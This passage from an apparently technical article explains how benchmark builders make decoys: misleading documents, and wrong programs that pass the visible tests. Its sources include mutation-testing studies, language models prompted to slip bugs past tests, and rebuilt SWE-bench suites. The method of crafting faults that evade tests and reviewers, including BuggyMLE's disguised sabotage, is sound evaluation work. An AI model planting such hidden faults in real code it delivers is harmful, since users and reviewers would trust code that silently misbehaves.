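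Their remedies also suit decoy tests. The name that links the database to the web search must appear in the database's output but not in the question, so the agent has to run the query to get it. The facts about that name are invented and use made-up words, so no model can have memorized them. A benchmark builder should also read the agents' tool calls, because if an agent chose correctly without opening a decoy's page, its success isn't evidence that it can tell the decoy from the answer.

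### Which wrong documents to keep

Sometimes the decoy is a document that gives the wrong answer. In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the agent a question and a fixed set of documents. Some contain the evidence, some are merely on the same topic, and some are distractors that a language model wrote to mislead. Their main rule is that a distractor must differ from the real evidence in a respect that the question specifies.

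One question is about carbon accounting boundaries in the 2018 version of the ISO 14064-1 standard, and the distractor describes the 2006 version. The agent can reject it by comparing the dates. If the question had mentioned only "ISO 14064-1", the older document would be a poor distractor, because the agent couldn't tell from the question which version was meant. The rule ensures that the agent always has the evidence it needs to reject a distractor. Each distractor also comes with a record of the condition that rules it out, so a reviewer can check it quickly.

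Yao and colleagues then give models different parts of each item to find faulty ones:

| What the model gets | What the test checks |
|---|---|
| Question and real evidence | A model can recover the answer. If not, they reject the item. |
| Question alone | Strong models fail. If they succeed, the item may test only memory. |
| Question and one on-topic document | The document contains no supporting evidence. |
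| Question and distractors | The distractors create a real need to check the evidence. |

A useful distractor is one that a model can reject only by checking the document against the conditions in the question. A wrong answer in the last test isn't enough to show that a distractor is useful, because the model might have failed over a confusing document or a confusing question. A careful model given only distractors should report that none of them answers the question.

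Another of their examples shows why an item needs all four tests. The question is how many teams qualified for the 2026 World Cup according to FIFA, and the distractor is a blog that says 32. The distractor follows the rule because the question specifies FIFA as the source. But most recent models can give the correct answer, 48, from memory, so the item would probably fail the memory test.

Items that pass the automatic tests go into a pool, and people audit a sample of them. The results also showed that most models' performance depended on where the real evidence appeared, even when they had all of it, and that performance often fell furthest when the evidence lay between distractors. Always putting the evidence first will make the decoys look weaker than they are, so the builder should randomize the order of the documents.

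### Real and invented candidates

| Source | Genuine candidates | Decoys | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Generated | Generated, some under separate instructions | Decoys have a recognisable style |
| Wang and colleagues | Generated | Generated by the same program | Unrealistic combinations |
| Deng and colleagues | Real | Real | Other valid answers; the famous one is always wrong |
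| Yao and colleagues | Real documents | Generated documents | Generated text gives decoys away |
| Yoon and colleagues | Invented facts | Invented facts | The answer is the most typical candidate |

A builder who invents the candidates knows every property of every item, so a program can compute Ans(V) and Ans(C) exactly. No model can have read about the items during training. The builder can also correct an imbalance, such as too few decoys at €140, by generating more in seconds. But a program that fills in every permitted combination of properties will produce some that no airline or hotel would offer, and good performance on such a catalogue may not carry over to a real one.

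Real candidates have realistic combinations of properties, and people can check them against the world, but those properties can change. If a hotel installs a ramp in June, it stops being a decoy, and a benchmark that nobody updates will mark correct bookings wrong. There may also be too few suitable candidates. In the invented catalogue, only 5 of 200 hotels passed the filters, and a second unstated need might leave none.

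Mixing real and generated pages is the riskiest choice if the right answers are real and the decoys are generated. An agent could separate them by writing style without reading the question, and models are good at recognising generated text in bulk even when a person can't see the difference in a single page. Whatever their source, the genuine candidates and the decoys should go through the same process. For the hotel catalogue, the builder could take real listings, check each entrance by phone, change the names, and have one model rewrite all the pages with the same instructions, including those of the three hotels with level entrances.

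## Writing wrong programs that pass the visible tests

For a programming task, the builder usually has one correct program and has to write the wrong ones. Software testers have been writing wrong programs on purpose since the 1970s to find gaps in their tests, and a decoy builder can use the same gaps.

### Mutation testing

Passing every test doesn't show whether the tests would have caught a mistake. In mutation testing, the tester makes copies of the program, puts a mistake in each, and counts how many mistakes the tests catch. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a student paper Lipton wrote in 1971.

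A mutation operator is a rule for making one small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or". The first formal set, for Fortran, had 22 operators. A tool applies each operator wherever it fits, and every changed copy of the program is a mutant. The tests kill a mutant if its result differs from the original's on at least one test. Otherwise, the mutant survives. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants that aren't equivalent.

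The operators produce only a tiny share of all possible mistakes, so the method depends on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write programs that are close to correct, so a few small changes would repair most faults. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed the second assumption, the coupling effect, which is that tests that uncover simple errors are in many cases also effective at uncovering much more complex ones.

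Jia and Harman report fairly strong support for the coupling effect among artificial faults. In Offutt's experiments on small programs, tests that killed the mutants with one change also killed over 99% of those with two or three. This suggests that a decoy builder gains little by combining random changes, since each extra change is another chance to fail a test. A small change in a place the tests miss is more likely to pass. However, those experiments didn't include combinations chosen to get past the tests.

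A surviving mutant that isn't equivalent to the original program is the decoy the builder wants. The builder therefore keeps it and leaves the tests as they are, whereas a tester would take it as a sign that the tests need improving.

Budd and colleagues ran an early contest of this kind, called a "beat the system" experiment. They took 11 programs with 25 known errors and had a highly skilled tester look for test data on which a wrong program gave the right answers while all its mutants failed. Such data meant that the wrong program had passed the mutation test, and he found it for 5 of the 25 errors. Three of the five were omissions: a missing path for a special case, a missing computation and a missing clause in a condition. Only ten of the 25 errors were omissions, too few to prove much, but Budd and colleagues plausibly explain the result by saying that someone who tests a program by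 changing what is in it has to guess at what is missing. Omissions are also hard for an agent to find when it reviews a decoy line by line, because none of the lines it reads is wrong.

### A parking fee with three visible tests

Suppose a hotel garage is free for the first three hours and then costs €1 an hour, up to a maximum of €10. Stays are in whole hours. This program computes the fee correctly:

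```
def fee(hours):
    if hours <= 3:
        return 0
    return min(hours - 3, 10)
```

The visible tests check stays of 2, 5 and 20 hours. The table shows the results for three changed copies of the program, with an 11-hour stay as a hidden test.

| Program | 2 hours | 5 hours | 20 hours | 11 hours (hidden) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | €0 | €2 | €10 | €8 | – |
| `min` becomes `max` | €0 | €10 | €17 | €10 | Killed |
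| `hours <= 3` becomes `hours < 3` | €0 | €2 | €10 | €8 | Equivalent mutant |
| Last line becomes `return 10 if hours > 10 else hours - 3` | €0 | €2 | €10 | €10 | Decoy |

The second change looks like a typical off-by-one error. It affects only a stay of exactly three hours. For that stay, the program now continues to the last line and returns 3 − 3 = 0, the same result as before.

The decoy caps the hours instead of the fee. It overcharges for stays of 11 and 12 hours and is right for every other stay. A programmer in a hurry could easily write it, and the task contains the evidence against it, since the stated maximum is €10 and there is no mention of ten hours.

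The tests kill one of the two non-equivalent mutants, so the mutation score is 50%. Adding the 11-hour test would raise the score to 100%, but the decoy would then fail the visible tests.

### Showing a language model the tests

A rule-based tool makes its changes regardless of what the tests check, but a language model can read the tests and look for something they miss. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps.

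The problems came from two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (378). The visible tests were the ones that come with the problems, an average of 7.7 per problem for HumanEval and 3 for MBPP. The hidden tests came from EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval with 80 times as many tests and MBPP with 35 times as many.

For each problem, the model received the problem statement, the correct solution and the visible tests. The prompt asked it to find valid inputs that the tests didn't cover, plan a minimal change, and trace the changed program through each test by hand before answering. The model had one attempt and couldn't run anything. A script extracted the program from the answer, ran the visible tests, and passed any survivor on to the hidden tests. Every mutant ended up in one of four classes:

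| Class | What happened |
|---|---|
| Invalid | The program didn't run properly or timed out. |
| Rejected | It ran but failed at least one visible test. |
| Success | It passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. |
| Undetected | It passed both sets of tests. |

In a matching condition, the prompt was the same but left out the tests. These are the shares of mutants in the Success class, which Kiele and colleagues call verified faults, for five models:

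| Model | HumanEval, without tests | HumanEval, with tests | MBPP, without tests | MBPP, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.2% | 87.8% | 23.0% | 79.1% |
| GPT 5.1 Codex Mini | 11.6% | 81.1% | 22.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.7% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.1% | 41.5% | 28.6% | 57.9% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 5.5% | 31.7% | 9.5% | 38.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives 87.7% for the best result, but 144 of 164 is 87.8%.)

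Without the visible tests in its prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the much weaker Qwen3-32B. It wrote working programs with real bugs, but the visible tests caught 143 of its 164 attempts. With the tests in the prompt, they caught four. Nearly all of the improvement came from getting bugs past the visible tests rather than from making more or better bugs.

An earlier experiment found no such benefit. According to Kiele and colleagues, one of the prompts in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) also included the existing tests, and it did slightly worse than the same prompt without them. They suspect that the earlier prompt only supplied the tests as background, while theirs told the model to write wrong programs that pass them. They didn't test this explanation, but a builder loses nothing by including the instruction.

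The prompt's wording mattered less than the choice of model. A second prompt made the model fill in a fixed template, with fields for what the tests covered and what they missed. This prompt made little difference to GPT 5.1 Codex Mini but cut GPT 4.1 Mini's rate on HumanEval from 31.7% to 16.5%.

Only 4.4% of the mutants made by mutmut, the rule-based tool in the comparison, were verified faults on HumanEval, and 5.7% on MBPP. But mutmut made about 17 mutants per HumanEval problem, while each language model made one, so it still produced 126 verified faults on HumanEval, compared with 144 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's faults are spread over 144 problems, whereas mutmut's may cluster on a few, so the language model is still the better choice for a builder who needs one decoy per task. A language model can also be faster. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini took 36.6 seconds per verified fault on HumanEval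 and mutmut took 54.0, because mutmut spent most of its time on useless mutants.

### Retries

Kiele and colleagues then let the two Gemini models try up to three times, with feedback after each failure. If the program didn't run, the feedback included the error message. If it failed a visible test, the feedback included the input, the expected output and the actual output. If it passed both sets of tests, the prompt encouraged a different approach.

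Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on HumanEval rose from 87.8% to 98.2%, with an average of 1.19 attempts per problem. Without the tests in the prompt, it still reached 83.5%, but it needed 2.27 attempts, roughly twice as many, because it was discovering the tests by failing them. A builder can therefore use the feedback loop to largely make up for a prompt that doesn't show the tests.

All of these problems are single functions with few visible tests. Kiele and colleagues did not vary how thorough the visible tests were, so the rates may be much lower against a strong test suite or in a large repository, where a fault can involve several files.

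### How subtle the faults were

A program that fails most of the hidden tests is an easy decoy to expose, because almost any extra test reveals it. Kiele and colleagues therefore measured the subtlety of each verified fault as

share of hidden tests failed = hidden tests that the mutant fails / all hidden tests

A decoy that fails a smaller share of the hidden tests has a subtler fault. If the hidden tests for the garage checked every whole-hour stay from 0 to 30 hours, the decoy would fail 2 of 31, or about 6%.

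Showing the models the tests did not make their faults subtler. The median share was roughly 10% to 30%, depending on the model, when the tests were in the prompt, and it was comparable when they were not. There was also no clear difference from mutmut. This is less surprising given that the measure covers only verified faults. Every mutant compared had already passed the visible tests, which removed the blatant faults from all three groups. Models given the tests got many more mutants past them, but those mutants were about as subtle as the few that passed by luck.

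The measure also depends on which inputs the hidden tests use, and it doesn't reflect how easy the fault is to see in the code. Changing `hours <= 3` to `hours <= 4` in the garage program makes it wrong only for a four-hour stay, so it fails 1 of the 31 hidden tests and counts as subtler than the decoy. But anyone who compares the code with the words "first three hours" will notice the 4. The share of hidden tests failed is therefore a better guide to difficulty for an agent that runs tests than for one that reads the code.

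### Sixty-five mutants that no test caught

Given its first prompt and the visible tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65 undetected mutants across the two benchmarks. Each could have been an equivalent mutant, meaning the model had failed to write a bug, or a real fault that the hidden tests missed, so one author read them all.

| Verdict | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real fault | 49 | A task asks how often one string occurs in another, and no test tries an empty string. |
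| Equivalent | 9 | The program computes the same results by a different procedure. |
| Ambiguous | 7 | A task asks for three dictionaries to be merged but doesn't say which value to keep when they share a key. |

Of the nine equivalent mutants, one was identical or had only cosmetic changes, five were rewrites with the same output, and three went wrong only on inputs the task rules out, such as negative numbers where the task specifies positive ones. The nine make up under 2% of the 542 mutants this model wrote. Kiele and colleagues cite estimates of 5% to 20% for mutants in general, so equivalent mutants may be less of a problem when a strong model writes mutants to target a specific gap in the tests. That may not hold for weaker models. GPT 4.1 Mini left 48 undetected mutants on HumanEval alone, which nobody reviewed.

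Counting the 49 real faults as successes would raise Gemini 3.1 Pro's combined rate on the two benchmarks from 82% to 91%. But a single reader made these judgements, and some are open to dispute. For example, a cautious builder would call the number of times the empty string occurs in "abc" ambiguous, because one programmer might say zero and another four, counting each gap between letters and both ends.

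The review also suggests that some of the 443 verified faults, which nobody checked by hand, may not be fair decoys. Of the 56 undetected mutants that behaved differently from the original, seven relied on a gap in the task description. A verified fault could do the same, failing the benchmark only because a hidden test enforces a convention that the task never mentions.

If the builder discards every survivor with no known failing input, they will lose some good decoys along with the equivalent mutants. At a rate of 65 in 542, that loss is acceptable.

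### Making the fault realistic

A decoy should also look like an honest attempt. A program with the line `if hours == 7: return 5` would pass all three garage tests, but the line's only purpose is to produce a wrong answer.

Kiele and colleagues' main prompt has several rules against this. The bug must show up on valid inputs. The model must not use arbitrary "magic numbers", tiny tolerances or tricks with floating-point precision, and it must not rewrite the whole function or introduce an obvious crash. These are only requests, and the study didn't measure whether the mutants looked realistic. A builder can partly enforce the rules with a script that flags any number in the decoy that appears in neither the task nor the correct program. In the garage example, the script would flag the 7 and the 4, but not the 10 in the real decoy, because the task mentions €10.

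*BuggyMLE* (2026) injects bugs into machine-learning code and rates each bug's realism from 1 to 5. Bugs rated 1 are overt sabotage with an invented comment to justify it. Those rated 2 or 3 use a real technique where it doesn't belong, such as rounding predicted probabilities to 0 or 1 when the score depends on their ranking. Those rated 4 or 5 look like honest mistakes.

One of the top-rated bugs would make a good decoy. The program should return the rank of each prediction, but it returns the indices that would sort the list. For the values 30, 10 and 20, counting from zero, the ranks are 2, 0, 1 and the sorting indices are 1, 2, 0. The two outputs are identical for every list of two different values and every list already in ascending order, so the program would pass visible tests that use only such lists.

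### Do mutants resemble real faults?

Research on whether mutants resemble real faults is mixed, partly because researchers define resemblance differently. Andrews (2005) compared mutants with known real faults, using programs with large pools of tests, and concluded that the two were similar. Faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. A later paper by Just, *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, compared mutants with 357 real faults from five open-source programs. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code the tests ran.

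Those results concern mutants in bulk, but few individual mutants look like real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults, according to how many tests failed and why. Only 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, although about half of the faults had at least one such mutant. A tester can grade a test suite using all the mutants together, but a decoy builder shows the agent one program at a time, so it matters that the other 90% are not strongly coupled to a real fault.

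Language models appear to do better than fixed operators. Kiele and colleagues cite a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times as high for language-model mutants in the *Comprehensive Study*. That rate counts a real bug as matched if the tests that reveal it also catch at least one of the mutants, which is a generous standard when there are many mutants. The same study also uses the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that two programs fail:

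Ochiai = tests that both fail / √(tests the mutant fails × tests the real bug fails)

If a mutant fails four tests, a real bug fails nine, and three of those tests are the same, the coefficient is 3 / √(4 × 9), or 0.5. It is 1 when both fail exactly the same tests, even if their code differs. In one of four case studies in *LLMorpheus* (2024), which uses a language model to mutate JavaScript, no mutant had the same code as the original bug, but two caused the same test failures.

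Agents also read code, and the simplest mutants are too easy to spot that way. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) had 12 language models review hardware designs written as code. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs that language models had written, but only 9 of 504 mutants of the same designs with a single changed operator. The suggested reason is that a swapped operator is one odd symbol in otherwise sound code, while a model's own bug sits in code that it generated to look right. This doesn't contradict Andrews's finding, which concerned detection by tests.

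The same reviewers also rejected about a fifth of the correct designs. Their tendency to reject would have raised their scores on a benchmark that contained only wrong programs, which is a good reason to show correct programs as often as decoys.

### Real wrong submissions and cues in style

The best model for a wrong program is one that somebody submitted. *Tricky^2* (2026) builds on a collection of 3,043 buggy programs that people wrote for 324 tasks. With a collection like this, a builder can run the real submissions and the artificial decoys on the same hidden tests and compare which tests they fail, how many lines they change, and whether they tend to leave out a case or get a formula wrong. Any buggy submission that passes the visible tests is already a decoy. It should appear next to correct submissions from the same source, because the agent could recognize an official solution by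 its tidiness.

Choosing artificial bugs that resemble real ones can matter more than having many of them. *RXSynth* (2026) reports an experiment by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a small set chosen this way was better training data than a larger unfiltered one. The experiment tested training data rather than a benchmark, but the same reasoning applies to benchmarks, because code can contain a genuine defect and still be unlike anything a person would write.

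Comments and formatting are the stylistic features most likely to reveal that a fault is artificial. *Tricky^2* therefore prompts the model to inject exactly one bug without changing the comments or formatting. If a model instead rewrites the whole function and drops the original comments, every decoy will have fewer comments than its partner.

People find it hard to recognise single artificial bugs. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers judged whether bugs were real or synthetic, and 55.17% of their 377 verdicts were right. They called 65% of the real bugs real, but also 55% of the synthetic ones. This small difference is roughly at the limit of what chance could explain. The experts in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) couldn't reliably tell its injected bugs from natural ones either.

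*WitnessGym* (2026) has a more careful design that a decoy builder could copy. It matched 700 injected bugs with 700 historical ones by repository and edit size, then asked two language models to tell them apart from the code changes alone. In 100 of the pairs, it also planted conspicuous artefacts in the injected code, because a score near chance could otherwise mean that the judges couldn't spot artificial code at all. The injected bugs resembled the historical ones in these comparisons.

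All three studies compare artificial bugs with real bugs, but an agent choosing between programs compares a wrong one with a correct one. A decoy that passes for an honest human mistake can still stand out beside an official solution written by someone else. As with the hotel pages, the correct program should go through the same process as the decoy, and an equivalent mutant has already done so. The `hours < 3` version of the garage program is correct, comes from the same kind of small edit as the decoy, and looks at least as suspicious, so it is a better program to pair with the decoy than the unedited original.

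## Confirming with hidden tests that a program is wrong

One failing input, the 11-hour stay, confirmed that the garage decoy was wrong. To look for such inputs across hundreds of programs, a builder runs a set of hidden tests on each one.

A test suite can accept a wrong program, as the garage suite would if no test covered a stay of 11 or 12 hours. It can also reject a correct one. Suppose a hidden test calls the garage program with a stay of −1 hours and expects the error message "invalid stay". The task never mentions negative stays, so a program that returns €0 for them is correct but fails the test.

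| | Hidden tests reject it | Hidden tests accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program | Confirmed decoy. Check: find the words in the task that the failing test enforces. | Missed decoy. Check: plant known mistakes and count how many the tests catch. |
| Right program | False decoy. Check: run correct solutions by other authors, and harmless rewrites of the reference solution. | Confirmed genuine solution. Check: run tests from a second source. |

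A missed decoy does little harm if the builder throws the program away, but if the builder mistakes it for a genuine solution, every candidate in the item will be wrong. A false decoy is a right answer that the benchmark marks wrong, like Hotel B with a ramp at the side door.

### How many rejected programs are right?

Builders will often ask a language model to write the hidden tests. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such tests separate right programs from wrong ones. They had coding agents write tests for the changes required in 619 tasks, each based on a software project, then ran those tests on 82,579 patches (sets of changes to existing code) from other runs of coding agents.

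On an average task, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. They reproduced the problem and judged every patch correctly on just 9.21% of tasks, the best result among 12 agents. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.12% of the incorrect patches and accepting 76.47% of the correct ones, but they reproduced the problem and judged every patch correctly on only 5.49% of tasks.

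How much harm a suite like GPT-5.6 Sol's would do depends on what the builder runs through it. Suppose it rejects 89% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones. (The second figure is slightly pessimistic, because Lu and colleagues also count a test run that gives no clear result as a failure to accept.)

| 1,000 candidates | Wrong programs rejected | Right programs rejected | Share of "decoys" that are right |
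|---|---|---|---|
| 950 wrong, 50 right | 846 | 25 | 3% |
| 200 wrong, 800 right | 178 | 400 | 69% |

The first row resembles a batch of deliberate mutants, nearly all of which are wrong. The second resembles a batch of honest attempts that have already passed the visible tests. False rejections outnumber the real decoys in the second batch, so a builder who collects honest attempts needs a hidden test suite that almost never rejects a correct program.

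The labels in this experiment came from each task's official tests, which can also be wrong. One task concerns Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its default setting listed several network addresses. Only the official tests check the order of the addresses, and only GPT-5.6 Sol's test requires an error when the list is empty. The issue specifies neither behaviour, so the patch that fails only on the order of addresses may be a false decoy. Lu and colleagues had already used a language model and a manual review to remove tasks with weak or overly specific official tests, but this task remained.

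### Strengthening a weak suite

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with an issue (the written report of what is wrong), the developers' fix (the gold patch), and the tests they submitted with it. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, which is much easier than separating every right fix from every wrong one.

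The method has six steps:

1. **Write new tests.** GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, then writes tests for corner cases.
2. **Loosen tests tied to one fix.** The model looks for tests that demand details of the gold patch and rewrites them. One new test for the astronomy library Astropy required an entire error message word for word. The rewritten test requires only a few key phrases and the names of the two columns involved. The gold patch must still pass.
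3. **Cover the code around the fix.** A program traces which lines in the same function or class feed values into the changed lines or use values from them. The model writes tests for any of these lines that no test has run.
4. **Make mutants.** The model writes up to two altered versions of the gold patch per problem, each meant to pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault.
5. **Vote on equivalence.** Three language models separately judge whether each mutant concerns the issue and whether it behaves like the gold patch. The majority decides.
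6. **Correct the suite.** If an equivalent mutant fails, the model loosens the tests that rejected it. If a non-equivalent mutant passes, the model writes a test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails.

Another Astropy problem illustrates the last step. A data format marks missing values with the word "NO", which can be written in any mix of upper and lower case. The gold patch accepts every mix, but the mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". The mutant passed the existing tests because they used only those two spellings, but a file containing "No" reveals the error.

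The vote agreed with human judgement on 98 of 100 mutants, which may be less impressive than it sounds. If 95 of the 100 were non-equivalent, a judge that always answered "non-equivalent" would agree on 95.

Mutants (steps 4 to 6) contributed much more than coverage (step 3). The new tests from the first two steps rejected at least one previously accepted patch on 190 problems. Adding coverage raised this to 198, and adding mutants raised it to 251. This fits Morell and Hamlet's old example of a faulty program that passed its tests even though they ran every path.

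Yu and colleagues then ran the finished suites on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. All of these patches had passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, failed the new suites. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth, and the new leader scored 65.4%.

Some of those 2,184 patches may be correct. Yu and colleagues read the new tests and found 53 problems whose tests still required details specific to the gold patch. In one, the developers had shortened a displayed value to 42 characters, and a test required that limit although the issue never mentioned it. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests by hand. Without the 53 problems, 1,683 rejected patches remain, or 15.2% of the total, and a cautious builder would start from those. Even a low rate of remaining errors could produce many false decoys. If every accepted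 patch were right and the suites had wrongly rejected 5% of all right patches, about 466 of the 2,184 would be false decoys, more than a fifth.

The new scores also correct for only one of the two errors. Yu and colleagues retested only patches that had already passed, so a score could fall but not rise. But some of the original tests are too strict. The developers' test in the first Astropy problem requires the exact error message, so an agent that fixed the fault but worded the message differently would have failed. The leading agent's true score could therefore be above 62.2%.

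### Decoys that agents have already written

A patch that passes the original tests and fails the new ones is a ready-made decoy. The builder shows the agent the original tests, which SWE-bench normally keeps hidden, and scores the agent on the new ones.

One of these patches concerns a "Save as new" button in Django, a framework for building websites. The button creates a new record, but Django showed it to users with permission to change records. According to the issue, it should depend on permission to add records instead. The agent's patch required both permissions. None of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them, so the patch passed. It makes a good decoy because anyone who reads the issue carefully can see the mistake.

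Yu and colleagues classified 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. Only one had an off-by-one error, a type that mutation operators easily produce. The many incomplete fixes resemble the omissions that the skilled tester missed in the experiment by Budd and colleagues. The 8,857 patches that passed both suites can serve as genuine solutions from the same source.

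Some of the rejections are less fair. In another Django problem, 25 patches passed a database password to an external program without first converting it to text. They fail only if the password is a number, and the original tests used only text. The builder should keep these patches only if the issue or the surrounding code shows that a password can be a number.

### How common surviving wrong programs are

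Weak tests were a known problem before SWE-bench Verified existed. In 2023, EvalPlus, an extended test collection, exposed wrong answers to short Python exercises that the standard tests had accepted. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts the resulting drop in pass rates at 15–20%. Kiele and colleagues later used EvalPlus as hidden tests.

Li and colleagues looked for the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified. They altered each gold patch with 32 mutation operators and with GPT-5-mini, removed variants that seemed equivalent, and ran the original tests on the rest. At least one variant passed on 385 of the 500 problems, or 77%. GPT-5-mini produced passing variants for 380 problems, and the operators did so for only 50.

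The 77% probably overestimates how many problems have a confirmed decoy, since some survivors may be equivalent to the gold patch despite the filters. Li and colleagues also wrote new tests, and kept a test only if the gold patch passed and at least one survivor failed. They discarded any test that failed on a harmless rewrite of the gold patch, such as one with renamed variables or a `for` loop turned into a `while` loop. A language model then screened out tests that still looked tied to the gold patch. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests and left validated tests for 211 problems, so a builder has a demonstrated failure on 42% of the problems. On the other 174 problems with survivors, either nobody has yet found a suitable test or the survivors aren't wrong.

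A manual review of 77 problems with survivors also suggests where to aim hidden tests. In 43, the original tests tried too few inputs. For example, one set of inputs for the machine-learning library scikit-learn gave the same results whether a program rounded numbers or cut off their decimals. In 15, the tests never ran one of the code paths the fix had changed, and in 13 they ran the code but checked too little of the result. The remaining six depended on something outside the program, such as a setting already present on the computer.

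The new tests by Li and colleagues lowered the scores of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 points. Yu and colleagues tested some of the same agents and found much larger drops:

| Agent | Original tests | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 68.8% | 61.2% |

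Either one set of suites misses many wrong patches or the other rejects many right ones, and probably both to some extent. Yu and colleagues used a stronger model and strengthened more problems, so their suites should catch more. Li and colleagues read 66 of the patches their tests rejected and found at most one doubtful case. This is good evidence that the rejections are sound, but it doesn't show how many wrong patches the tests missed. They also ran an older method, UTBoost, on the same ten agents. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and their own tests rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists.

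The safest decoys are the patches that several independent test suites reject, the safest genuine solutions are those that all of the suites accept, and a person should read the rest.

### Starting from a changed requirement

A failing test is easier to defend if it corresponds to a sentence in the task. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gets this correspondence by changing the task's text before the code. In each of its 100 tasks, an agent must implement a written proposal for a large software system. To make a mutant, a language model removes or alters one requirement in the proposal, and another step changes the reference solution to match the altered version.

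For the garage, a model might change "up to a maximum of €10" to "€10 for any stay over ten hours". A program that follows the altered sentence is the garage decoy. Peng and colleagues record the requirement each mutant breaks and a situation in which the difference shows, so a reviewer doesn't have to rely on a test alone.

The researchers kept 1,688 mutants that still passed the tests of existing features. The original tests for the new features killed 1,031 of them, a mutation score of 61.08%. After the researchers added 754 tests, most of them aimed at particular surviving mutants, the score rose to 95.97% and 68 mutants were left. The second score is weak evidence of how well the tests catch mistakes that nobody has planted, because it was measured on the same mutants the new tests were written for. Setting aside a fifth of the mutants until the suite was finished would have given a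 better estimate.

Their audit also protects correct programs that are structured differently from the reference solution. It rejects any test that depends on the reference solution's internals or on a newly introduced name that the proposal doesn't contain. If a mutant differs from the reference solution only in an internal detail, the model is instructed to report this instead of writing a test that inspects the detail.

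### One model writing both the program and the test

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) studies tests that a language model writes from a bug report. The usual standard is that such a test should fail on the buggy program and pass on the developers' fix, but a test can meet this standard and still accept many wrong fixes. In one example, a mathematics library printed some fractions without the brackets they needed. A test that checked only that the output differed from the known wrong string would pass on the developers' fix, but also on a wrong fix that avoided the problem by simplifying the fraction first.

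To measure this, the paper has a language model make a pool of plausible wrong fixes for each bug. Some hide the symptom, some fix only part of the bug, and some work only for particular inputs. Each one then runs against the new test and the developers' test:

| | Passes the developers' test | Fails the developers' test |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the new test | The tests agree | The new test is too lax |
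| Fails the new test | The new test is stricter | The tests agree |

The paper calls a test lax if at least 20.2% of the pool falls in the top-right cell. That cut-off is the median, so about half the tests are lax by definition, and the split doesn't show how common the fault is. The split does predict how useful a test will be. Giving an agent a stricter test raised its rate of successful repairs by 8.5 points. A lax test made no difference, and a test that rejected the developers' fix lowered the rate by 3.6 points.

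When one agent wrote the fix and the test together, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, compared with the 10.6% expected if the two kinds of error were independent. This is probably because an agent that misreads the bug report makes the same mistake in both. Similarly, a model that misunderstands the parking rules could write a faulty reference solution and a hidden test that agrees with it, then label a correct program as the decoy. A different model, or preferably a person, should write the hidden tests from the task description alone.

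### Testing features together

*SpecBench* has 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel. The agent gets a full written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine those features and are meant to add no requirements, so this division avoids many disputes over labels.

In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows, and filter the groups. A hidden test requires all three in one query. The garage tests have the same structure by accident. The 2-hour stay tests the free period, the 5-hour stay tests the hourly rate, and the 20-hour stay tests the maximum. The decoy passes all three and fails at 11 hours, where the free period and the maximum both matter.

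Every task has a reference program that passes both suites. This proves that the tests are consistent with each other, but someone still has to read the hidden tests to check that the specification implies each one.

The benchmark's measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

so a program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones has a gap of 65 points. Most agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their hidden scores differed widely. Claude Code, for instance, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points whichever of three search methods directed it.

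Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, according to the paper's text and figure (the abstract gives 28). Length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it predicts the gap on any one task poorly.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

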